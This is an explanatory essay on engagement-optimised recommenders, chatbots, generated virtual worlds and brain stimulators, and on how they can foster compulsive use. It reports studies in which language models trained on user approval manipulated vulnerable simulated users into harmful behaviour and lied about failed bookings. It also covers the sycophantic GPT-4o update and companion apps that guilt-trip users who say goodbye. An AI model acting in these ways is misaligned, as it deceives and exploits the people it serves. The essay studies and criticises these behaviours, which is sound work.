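In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms mistake what users consume for what they want. A party host makes the same mistake when a guest absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would move it.

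Their model splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post or video in front of it. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
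- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the content's "moreishness", the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without consulting the reflective self.

A session therefore has a wanted part, followed by an unwanted part that lasts until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. On average:

- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
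- net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected net benefit is below zero, the reflective self stays away from the app.

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the wanted part lasts five items and is worth 2 units per item. The platform then makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
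| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, meaning how strongly it tempts users to keep going, engagement always peaks at the point where users get nothing out of the session. As the platform increased moreishness, sessions would get steadily longer until users suddenly quit, much as some very heavy users of social media delete their accounts.

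Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If the platform had instead raised q to 0.9, with no moreishness, users would view ten items and gain 20 units. Moreishness alone, with p at about 0.83, could also produce ten-item sessions, but users would gain only 5 units. A company that measured only session length couldn't tell these cases apart. Engagement is a fair guide to benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, which may be true of a language course but is less likely for an endless video feed.

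The model probably underestimates the risk of compulsive use. It assumes that users can predict what they will gain from a visit and stay away if it would leave them worse off. Griffiths's accountant tried several times to stay away and failed. The model also leaves out how past use changes a person, which is one reason Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction.

Recognising how a system attracts them doesn't necessarily stop users from being attracted. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, participants who recognised a chatbot's flattery still felt drawn to it.

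### A toy comparison of two designs

The gap between use and benefit also appears across sessions. In this toy example with invented numbers, a company chooses between two versions of a virtual world. If r is the chance that a user returns after each session, the expected number of sessions is 1/(1 − r).

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit per session | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Chance of return | 60% | 80% |
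| Expected sessions | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total benefit | 7.5 units | 5 units |

A company that ranks the designs by engagement will choose B, although users would be better off with A. If B gave more than 1.5 units per session, it would be better for users as well as more engaging.

The example also assumes that the value of a session stays fixed. Suppose design B gradually changes its users until they rate each session at 2 units instead of 1. B is then worth 10 units by their new standards, which beats A, but it is still worth 5 by their old ones.

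### Raising the score by changing the user

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this problem with a feed. The simulated users chose items they liked, but their tastes also drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged.

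One recommender was designed to maximise engagement with the next item only. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long term, and it moved users' tastes much further towards a single point. A third also optimised for the long term, but the researchers penalised it for moving users away from their initial tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The scores below measure the recommendations' value by three standards.

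| Judged by | Next item only | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by the users' initial standards. The penalty made that value positive and also reduced engagement somewhat.

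The simulation is a proof of concept. The researchers designed it so that changing people's tastes would increase the system's reward, and they acknowledge that not every real setting works this way. The results in the table also come from training that used the simulated users' true responses, which no company has for real people.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, some of the same researchers later worked out when such an incentive exists (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a user called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure, because Bob hates it, but gains 100 points for each later one, so it has a net gain by the third.

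The system in this example scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning do roughly the same when they count clicks as they happen. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the user can change only once and can't change back. They prove that if the changed user would give a higher average score than the original user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by making the change.

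No planning horizon is safe in every case. Shortening the horizon would remove the incentive to convert Bob, but it can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models how people respond to a feed that is changing their opinions. In the model, users who keep consuming passively drift the most. Those who steadily cut down return to their original opinions but eventually get nothing from the platform. Compulsive users, however, find it difficult to cut down.

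Evidence from a real platform also suggests that a recommender can make a temporary change in behaviour last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a campaign intended to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. This doesn't establish that users' underlying preferences changed, because the feed may have become better at serving tastes they already had.

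### Language models trained on users' approval

A language model could influence people more directly than a feed can, because it writes its own replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users asked a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and some rated it highly if it encouraged them to give in.

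When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. As in the gaming studies, average results can hide harm to a small minority.

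Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and later thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because a small test with real users had gone well,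 even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

That update changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. A test at Meta isolated the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that users can add to a reply. They randomly assigned users to an ordinary version or one of two trained versions. The more strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, or about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

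Training on approval taught the model to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one. Training on approval therefore doesn't necessarily make a chatbot prolong conversations. What a system learns depends on the exact signal, and a small change in that signal could reverse this effect.

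Neither company reported whether its model had changed what users wanted, but newer work gives some reasons for concern. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which used posts from Reddit, found that models became more sycophantic when users expressed emotion. If this holds for game characters, they would agree with Dana more on the night of her bad day at work than on a normal night. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots encourage emotional attachment, cites a mathematical model in which constant agreement could lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion. In that model, warning users about sycophancy was not enough to prevent the delusion.

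### Satisfaction, simulated users and good teachers

Companies can reasonably reply that they don't just maximise use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

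Long-term measures should help with clickbait and with flattery that people tire of. They would not fix the toy example, where the worse design has better retention, or Bob's case, because he is satisfied once he has changed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to spend on a platform and comparing that with how long they stayed. Such a survey might well have shown that Griffiths's accountant had a problem, but it would not identify Bob.

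Another objection is that results from simulated users may be misleading. Williams and colleagues used language models to play most of their users, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. They reply that the result needs only a few real people to reward harmful advice, which seems plausible. The two company reports also support the basic mechanism, since training on real users' approval seems to have made models more agreeable or more gushing. But that is much milder than encouraging drug use, and neither report covers whether the model treated vulnerable people differently. OpenAI did find that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, which is a reason to check for such differences.

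The simulations may also have understated the risk. Williams and colleagues tried training models to plan up to ten steps ahead, but the training was too unstable to make the models noticeably more harmful. This was a limit of their 2024 method. Kuaishou had already trained its video feed to bring people back over much longer periods.

The hardest objection to answer is that every good teacher changes what people want. A music teacher can give a bored child a love of the cello, and a novel can leave its reader wanting to travel. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools deliberately develop values such as fairness, and that public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. They argue that any system people interact with will shape their preferences to some extent, so an AI system can't avoid the issue by trying to be neutral.

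This is a good argument against banning all influence, but a system rewarded for engagement still differs from a teacher. A good teacher hopes the child will eventually play without lessons, whereas a system rewarded for return visits receives no reward when a user no longer needs it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours adapting models to individuals, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become its users' wishes. A preference shift that raises the system's score therefore deserves more suspicion than one that lowers it.

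### Tests for legitimate influence

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell acceptable changes in preference from unacceptable ones. The first five tests below are simplified versions of objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024.

| Test | A change is acceptable if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | The user's earlier self would approve of the result | It can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
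| Later preferences | The user approves afterwards | Bob approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them |
| Natural change | It would have happened without the system | It rules out changes for the better that need the system's help |
| Agreement | No version of the user is worse off by their own standards than without the system | It often permits nothing at all |
| Ideal preferences | It serves the preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which those are |
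| Fair process | It came about through honest means | It is hard to apply to experiences that don't work by argument |

Relying on users' original preferences can also fail in a less obvious way. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI assistant that served that ambition would push him into becoming a poet and keep him there, however miserable he became.

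The natural-change test is hard to apply in a virtual world. For a video feed, the 2022 simulation used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. A world that an AI system generates for one person has no obvious equivalent. A fixed version of the same world might come closest, but someone would have chosen that design too.

A formula based only on what users want before and after can't determine whether the influence on them was desirable. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with opera, the numbers can stay exactly the same. He dislikes the first few performances and then comes to love them, and most people would call that an education. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

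Tests of process try to supply the missing information by examining how the change came about. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which tries to win people over for a given purpose, with Socratic discussion, which leaves them to work out their own view. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes part of this measurable. In experiments in the US, the UK and India, covering conversations about public policy, finance and health, researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Separate measures are useful because manipulation can fail and people can also be persuaded by honest arguments.

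However, a game rarely argues with anyone. When a friendly character asks Dana for help with a bridge, the character doesn't lie or threaten her, but the system chose that moment because she was about to leave. A test that checked only the character's words would miss this. Companies' records may not reveal how the system influences users either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studied people whose moral choices changed over time, concludes that deciding whether an AI system should follow a change requires understanding the mechanism behind it. For example, someone who starts choosing longer sessions might have discovered a passion or lost touch with their friends.

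Kanwal and Tran combine several standards for changes in people's values. The changes should be coherent, grounded in knowledge and protected from manipulation, they should give people more power over their lives, and people should endorse them on reflection. The last standard is attractive because it lets the user decide, but Kanwal and Tran also describe evidence that how people are asked about their preferences changes their answers. In an immersive world, the system that changed a user's preference might also control the character who asks about it, and the user might have grown to trust that character.

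Compulsive use is often easier to judge than these examples. Suppose Dana planned to stop at 11 before she put on her headset, but kept going and wished the next morning that she had stopped. She wanted to continue only while she was in the headset, so we can see that the system worked against her without a full theory of legitimate influence.

A user who no longer makes such plans is much harder to judge. After a year, Dana might sincerely say that she wants to be in the virtual world every night and doesn't miss her old friends. A trial comparing adaptive and fixed worlds could show whether adaptation tends to cause such changes, but researchers would still have to decide whether the changes were bad.

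## AI characters and generated worlds

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of a text chatbot, but nobody appears to have run such a trial in a virtual world. In a large UK trial of text chatbots, people who spent a month with friendlier versions were sadder when the chats ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship, although the friendliness had lost much of its appeal by then. The trial did not measure whether anyone lost control of their use.

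A headset would give an AI character a voice and a body, and AI could also generate the world around the character. In November 2026, Google gave some subscribers access to a model that generates explorable worlds with talking characters, but each session lasts only a minute or two. Generated worlds for headsets are still crude prototypes.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines chatbots that behave as if they want a relationship with the user. These chatbots joke, express emotion, claim to have had their own experiences and show interest in the user's life. The topic matters beyond companion apps because a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general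 assistants such as ChatGPT.

The researchers made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed only in how strongly they sought a relationship. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a list of adjustments that makes warm replies more likely, and added it to the activations partway through the model:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

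λ sets the strength and direction of the steering. The model is warmest at 1, behaves normally at 0, and is cold and formal at −1. The other two versions used 0.5 and −0.5. Steering is more reliable than instructing a model to be friendly. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a chat, strongly steered versions barely changed, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

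In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, each at the same dose throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK politics, and gave half of them a chatbot with memory. Of those who started chatting, 91% were still taking part at the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

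The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | 0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 points |
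| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | 14.5 points |

The warm versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank over the month, but more than half of the change came from higher ratings of the cold versions of the chatbot. Those rose by 0.19 points per session, or almost 4 points over the month. Ratings of the warm versions fell only slightly, by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points.

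By contrast, sadness about the end of the week's chats, which the researchers used as a sign of wanting, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, just before people lost access. Some of it may have been regret at the end of a pleasant paid study, but that would have affected people with cold chatbots too. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, so a deepening friendship doesn't explain the sadness well.

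Repeated use seems to matter, because a single session with the warm versions had no detectable effect a month later on people's intention to seek AI companionship. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, so comparing those two groups gives weaker evidence than comparing doses.

A moderate dose of warmth, 0.5, produced the highest engagement ratings, attachment and interest in future companionship, while people reacted less well to the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be more than halfway to the dose with the largest effects. The 11-point lead is measured against deliberately cold chatbots, so it is larger than what a company would gain by making a typical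 assistant friendlier.

For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while sadness at parting rose. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that one extra person shows the pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. When they compared warm chatbots discussing emotional topics with cold ones discussing politics, the estimate was one extra person for every 11. However, they sorted people by the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by two would count, even though changes that small fall far short of compulsive use.

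The warm versions slightly improved people's mood after a chat, but this benefit shrank with repeated chats. After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. The estimates are precise enough that a large average effect is unlikely, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people.

This is the best available evidence that an AI character can separate wanting from liking, but the study's conditions would hide compulsive use. The researchers set the schedule and paid participants to keep to it, so each person chatted for at most a few hours over the month. Participants couldn't stay up late chatting and never had to try to stop.

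### What the memory result means for personalisation

Half the participants used a chatbot with a memory of their earlier conversations. After each chat, a second model summarised what the person had said, including facts, preferences and feelings, and the chatbot received these summaries before the next session. Participants rated whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, and the average score was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without it.

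Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and made AI seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points), but most other effects were too small to detect. Warmth also gave people the impression of being remembered, since among those whose chatbot remembered nothing, people with warm versions rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering them.

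In this trial, a friendly manner mattered much more than knowledge of the user. This counts against the common claim that AI companions are hard to leave because they know so much about their users. A company could get most of the measured effect by giving every user the same fixed personality.

But the memory in the trial was a simple kind of personalisation. It gave the chatbot facts to mention, but the system didn't use them to choose whatever would keep the person chatting. A chatbot with memory might ask Dana how her bridge is coming along, while an adaptive system could learn that she tends to leave after a quiet spell and have a character ask her a question just before one.

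An adaptive system could also personalise the dose. Suppose that two users rate a character at three levels of warmth:

| | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 70 | 66 | 40 |
| Fay | 44 | 66 | 72 |
| Average | 57 | 66 | 56 |

In an invented example, a company that must pick one dose for everyone would choose 0.5 and get an average rating of 66. A system that learned each person's favourite would give Eli 0 and Fay 1, raising the average to 71. The trial can't show whether real people differ this much, because each participant experienced only one dose. The trial tested a chatbot with memory, but not one that adapts its personality.

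### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In a four-week study, researchers from OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Participants chose how much to chat beyond a small daily minimum.

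An early version of the paper reported that voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. The revised version reports no significant effect of any of these assignments on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to chat more had consistently worse outcomes, but the amount they chatted was not randomised, so heavy use might make people lonely or lonely people might use a chatbot more.

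The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth directly, over a wide range, with about 400 people at each dose. The OpenAI and MIT researchers divided 981 people among nine combinations of voice and topic, about 109 in each, so they could have missed small effects. The trials seem to differ on personal topics, which increased reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points in the UK trial, but Kirk and colleagues compared them with political debates, which seem unlikely to make people rely on a chatbot.

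The lack of a clear voice effect suggests that adding human qualities does not automatically make a chatbot harder to leave. This is relevant to virtual worlds because voice is a step from a text companion towards an embodied one, though a voice on a phone is still very different from a character who stands in front of the user.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A farewell is a useful moment to study because the user has said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. In 37% of them, the app replied with an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

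The researchers then reproduced these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That ratio probably looks so large partly because people usually do very little after saying goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Some tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app.

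These experiments provide causal evidence that an AI character can prolong a chat against a user's stated intention, for reasons other than pleasure. But they cover minutes of use rather than months, and an angry reply to a pushy chatbot is not a symptom of addiction. The effect on people's wish to leave may also limit such tactics, because a system that planned further ahead might learn to avoid clumsy guilt trips, though it might instead learn which users tolerate them.

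Training a chatbot on users' reactions also doesn't always make it discourage them from leaving. When Meta trained its chatbot to get more heart reactions, it said goodbye more often. In the UK trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, although this was optional and took up their own time. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. A character that accepts a goodbye warmly may be kinder than one that pleads with the user to stay or responds with indifference.

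The software around the character can also pressure users to stay. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Character.AI warned users who wanted to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

### Accounts from people who struggled to stop

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. They describe an "AI Genie" effect, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, and three types of addiction:

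- **Escapist roleplay:** the user escapes into stories and acts them out with the chatbot.
- **Pseudosocial companion:** the user treats the chatbot as a friend or partner.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole:** the user keeps pursuing information through the chatbot.

People reported conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to quit, which match two of Griffiths's components. Multiple cases involved sexual content. The methods that people found helpful for quitting varied by type of use. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed more promising for escapist roleplay.

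Unlike the randomised trials, these accounts include people who tried to stop and failed. But they can't show how common such people are or whether the chatbot caused their problems. The researchers searched for posts using words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so they mostly found people who already thought they had a problem. Someone who quit without difficulty had little reason to post, and no clinician examined the people who did. Shen and colleagues cite other researchers who doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful concept, because there is little evidence of serious impairment.

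The types are still useful for thinking about virtual worlds. Roleplay and companionship could become more absorbing if the user could walk around in the story or sit beside the companion. A headset would add less for someone who keeps asking questions, since reading text in a headset is often less comfortable than on a phone. A trial that recorded only total hours would combine these groups and might miss a large effect on one of them.

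Companies may also miss such problems in ordinary safety tests. A tester can spot a violent or obscene reply on its own, but dependence develops across many conversations. Chalkidis and Søgaard give this as one reason AI developers concentrate on other risks. The UK results support their point, because the effect on companionship intentions did not appear after one session.

### How a world model generates each moment

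An ordinary game engine stores a virtual world as a set of objects and draws them from the player's position. A world model, in the sense used here, is an AI model that generates the pictures directly in response to the user's actions. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey by Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), gives the basic formula. With words in place of its symbols, it is:

next frame ~ P(frame | history, action, prompt)

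The symbol "~" means that the model draws the next frame from a range of possibilities, some more likely than others. The process repeats many times a second:

1. The user acts, for example by pressing a key or turning their head.
2. The model combines this action with the history, which contains the earlier frames, actions and prompts.
3. It also takes account of any current prompt, such as "it starts to rain".
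4. It generates the next frame, adds it to the history and waits for the next action.

This explains two common faults. Every new frame depends partly on frames the model generated earlier, so small errors build up and the picture drifts from the original scene. Many models also have trouble keeping places consistent while the user can't see them. If Dana turns away from a half-built bridge, it may look different when she turns back, because the model has no stored bridge to redraw.

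The prompt is the most important part of the formula for compulsive use. Users now usually write it themselves and so decide what happens, but an adaptive system could write it instead. For Dana, it might write "a friendly character walks over and asks for help". The world model would then generate the scene without needing any information about her or an engagement objective of its own.

AI-written instructions can already direct a generated world in real time. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a page about the company's newest world model, describes a robotics experiment in which a language model writes a step-by-step plan and passes the steps to the world model as captions while the simulation runs. A system designed to encourage compulsive use would also need data about the user and an objective such as maximizing minutes played, and there is no sign that Google has built one.

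### Genie 4

Google announced Genie 4 in late October 2026. It was the company's first real-time world model to generate sound, and at first only selected testers could use it, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). On November 18, the company opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*.

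Users inside a world can type a request to change the weather, move the camera or add a character, and characters can talk to them directly. The version that Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) introduced in *Project Genie* in January did not allow such live changes and limited each world to 60 seconds.

Genie 4 sessions are still short. Google DeepMind gives a limit of "around a minute of continuous interaction". 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites The Verge for up to two minutes of coherent scenes. Both are far shorter than the three hours or more that many VRChat users in Japan spend at a time.

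Google DeepMind warns that objects and details drift more after several complex live edits and as a session runs longer. An adaptive system that kept changing the world to hold someone's attention could therefore make that world inconsistent sooner. Interactions among several characters also remain difficult, which would limit a generated social world.

Short sessions don't rule out compulsive use, because people can watch short videos for hours. A user could start one world after another, drawn each time by not knowing what will appear. A relationship with a character would need more continuity, but the world model wouldn't have to provide it. A company could save a text summary of each meeting, as the UK researchers did, and use it to recreate the character next time.

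凤凰网 also reports a comment on X that a finished version could be "spiritual opium" on an epic scale. The commenter was reacting to a demonstration, and no published evidence yet shows how people use Genie 4 over weeks or months.

### How close generated worlds are to a headset

Generating a world is much harder for a headset, because the view has to move almost as soon as the user turns their head. A longer delay breaks the feeling of presence and may make the user feel sick.

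*Generated Reality* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that shows how large the gap was in early 2026. A Meta Quest 3 tracked the user's head and the joints of both hands and sent the data to a remote computer, which generated video and streamed it back. The system produced 11 frames per second with a delay of 1.4 seconds, 70 times the 20 milliseconds below which the researchers consider a delay imperceptible.

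Much of the delay comes from generating frames in groups of 12. At 11 frames per second, each group takes about 1.1 seconds, so a movement made just after a group begins has to wait for the next one. Picture quality also fell noticeably after a few seconds because of drift.

Even so, the hand tracking worked in a test where eleven people had eight seconds to press a button, open a jar or turn a steering wheel. With hand control, they succeeded in 71.2% of attempts, which matches 47 out of 66. In the comparison version, which used only head tracking and a written description of the task, the model completed 3.0% of attempts. People rated their sense of control at 4.21 out of 7 with hand tracking and 1.74 without it. This is good evidence that hand tracking increases people's control over a generated scene, but the tasks were too short to show whether anyone would want to stay in one.

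Xie and colleagues expect it to be an enormous challenge to deliver high resolution, a separate image for each eye, very low delay and long sessions on a wearable computer. But world models are improving quickly, and larger companies have much more computing power than this team used.

Some companies already own most of the pieces needed for a system that maximises engagement. Google has Genie 4, YouTube's recommender and an operating system for headsets. ByteDance runs the video app Douyin, develops AI models and owns the headset maker Pico. The Information reported in 2025 that Pico was working on lightweight mixed-reality goggles. Owning these pieces doesn't mean that either company plans to combine them in this way.

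An immersive AI companion doesn't require a fully generated world. An ordinary game engine can draw the room and the character's body fast enough for a headset, while a language model determines what the character says and does. People tolerate a one-second delay in conversation much better than one in the image when they turn their heads. For compulsive use, a believable character in an ordinary VR game is therefore a more immediate concern than a fully generated world.

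### From text companions to embodied characters

Some findings about text chatbots probably apply to embodied characters. People became attached to chatbots through short typed chats, even though they knew the software was not a person, and giving the character a body seems unlikely to prevent that. The novelty of a friendly manner would probably also fade in a headset, though perhaps more slowly if the character could keep offering new things to do with the user.

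The best dose of friendliness is much less certain. Kirk and colleagues compare the reaction against their warmest version to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. A realistic body might make strong displays of emotion feel more natural, so people would accept a higher dose. It could also make them creepier, because a character who leans in and claims to have missed the user is harder to ignore than a line of text.

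Warmth and flattery were strongly linked, so some of the participants' attachment may have come from the chatbot agreeing with them. The steered model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though participants used a narrower range of doses. A game character that is warm but willing to disagree might have a weaker effect, which would be worth testing.

Goodbyes could change the most when AI companions move from text to embodied characters. A text companion can only send another message, which the user can avoid reading by closing the app, but an embodied character could look hurt or follow the user towards the exit. However, users have to take a headset off eventually, while they can keep using a companion on their phone in bed.

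Researchers could separate these effects by extending the experiment on planned stopping times suggested earlier for headsets. Each participant would interact with the same character in a text chat, on a flat screen or in a headset. Within each group, the character would have a fixed personality for half the participants and would adapt to keep the other half from leaving. If adaptation made people overrun their planned stopping times by more in the headset than in the text chat, without making them enjoy the extra time more, that would be direct evidence that immersion makes an adaptive character riskier. If the fixed and adaptive characters had the same effect in every group, a friendly manner would be a bigger concern than personalisation.

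## Devices that stimulate the brain's reward system

A brain stimulator acts directly on the brain, whereas an AI character can affect it only through the senses. At least one patient has used an implanted stimulator compulsively. Her case doesn't show how common such use would be, and no company appears to have demonstrated a consumer device that could have the same effect. Focused ultrasound is the most promising way to reach the brain's deep reward regions without surgery, but in late 2026 it is still mainly a research tool.

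### Reading the brain and altering it

Some devices only record brain activity, such as the EEG headphones described in *Neurable launches its newest brain-scanning headphones* (Cooper, 2026). Stimulators send energy into the brain to change what its cells do. This energy can be an electric current from an implanted electrode, a magnetic pulse from a coil on the scalp, or ultrasound.

The same technology can be used to read the brain or to alter it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. Other companies use ultrasound to alter the brain. People call both kinds of product "brain-computer interfaces", so the label doesn't show whether a device can alter its user's brain.

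A closed-loop stimulator has to do both. Dana's building game could change only what she saw and heard, but a stimulator might make her want to stay even if nothing in the game changed.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats kept returning to the part of a box where they had received electrical stimulation of reward-related brain areas. They also let the rats work for the stimulation, for example by pressing a lever. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* credits this method with helping researchers map the brain's reward pathways.

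The effect is especially strong in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through those pathways. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats with unlimited access may press the lever for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. They will also endure electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever. In an unpublished story from the same review, macaques gripped the control so hard that a mechanic had to use an aircraft landing-gear motor to pull it away.

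This looks like compulsive use, but a lever press shows only that an animal will work for the stimulation, not that it enjoys it. Kent Berridge and colleagues measured wanting and liking separately. They judged liking by a rat's facial reactions to a sweet taste, and wanting by how hard the rat would work. *On the physiology of jouissance* describes the key result, which was that rats still liked sugar when researchers blocked dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system.

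Liking seems to depend on much smaller areas. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes "hedonic hotspots" in two deep regions of the rodent brain, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. Activating cells there can raise or lower an animal's liking for sweetness, or change its wanting instead, depending on the exact spot. A device could therefore reach the intended region and still have an unintended effect.

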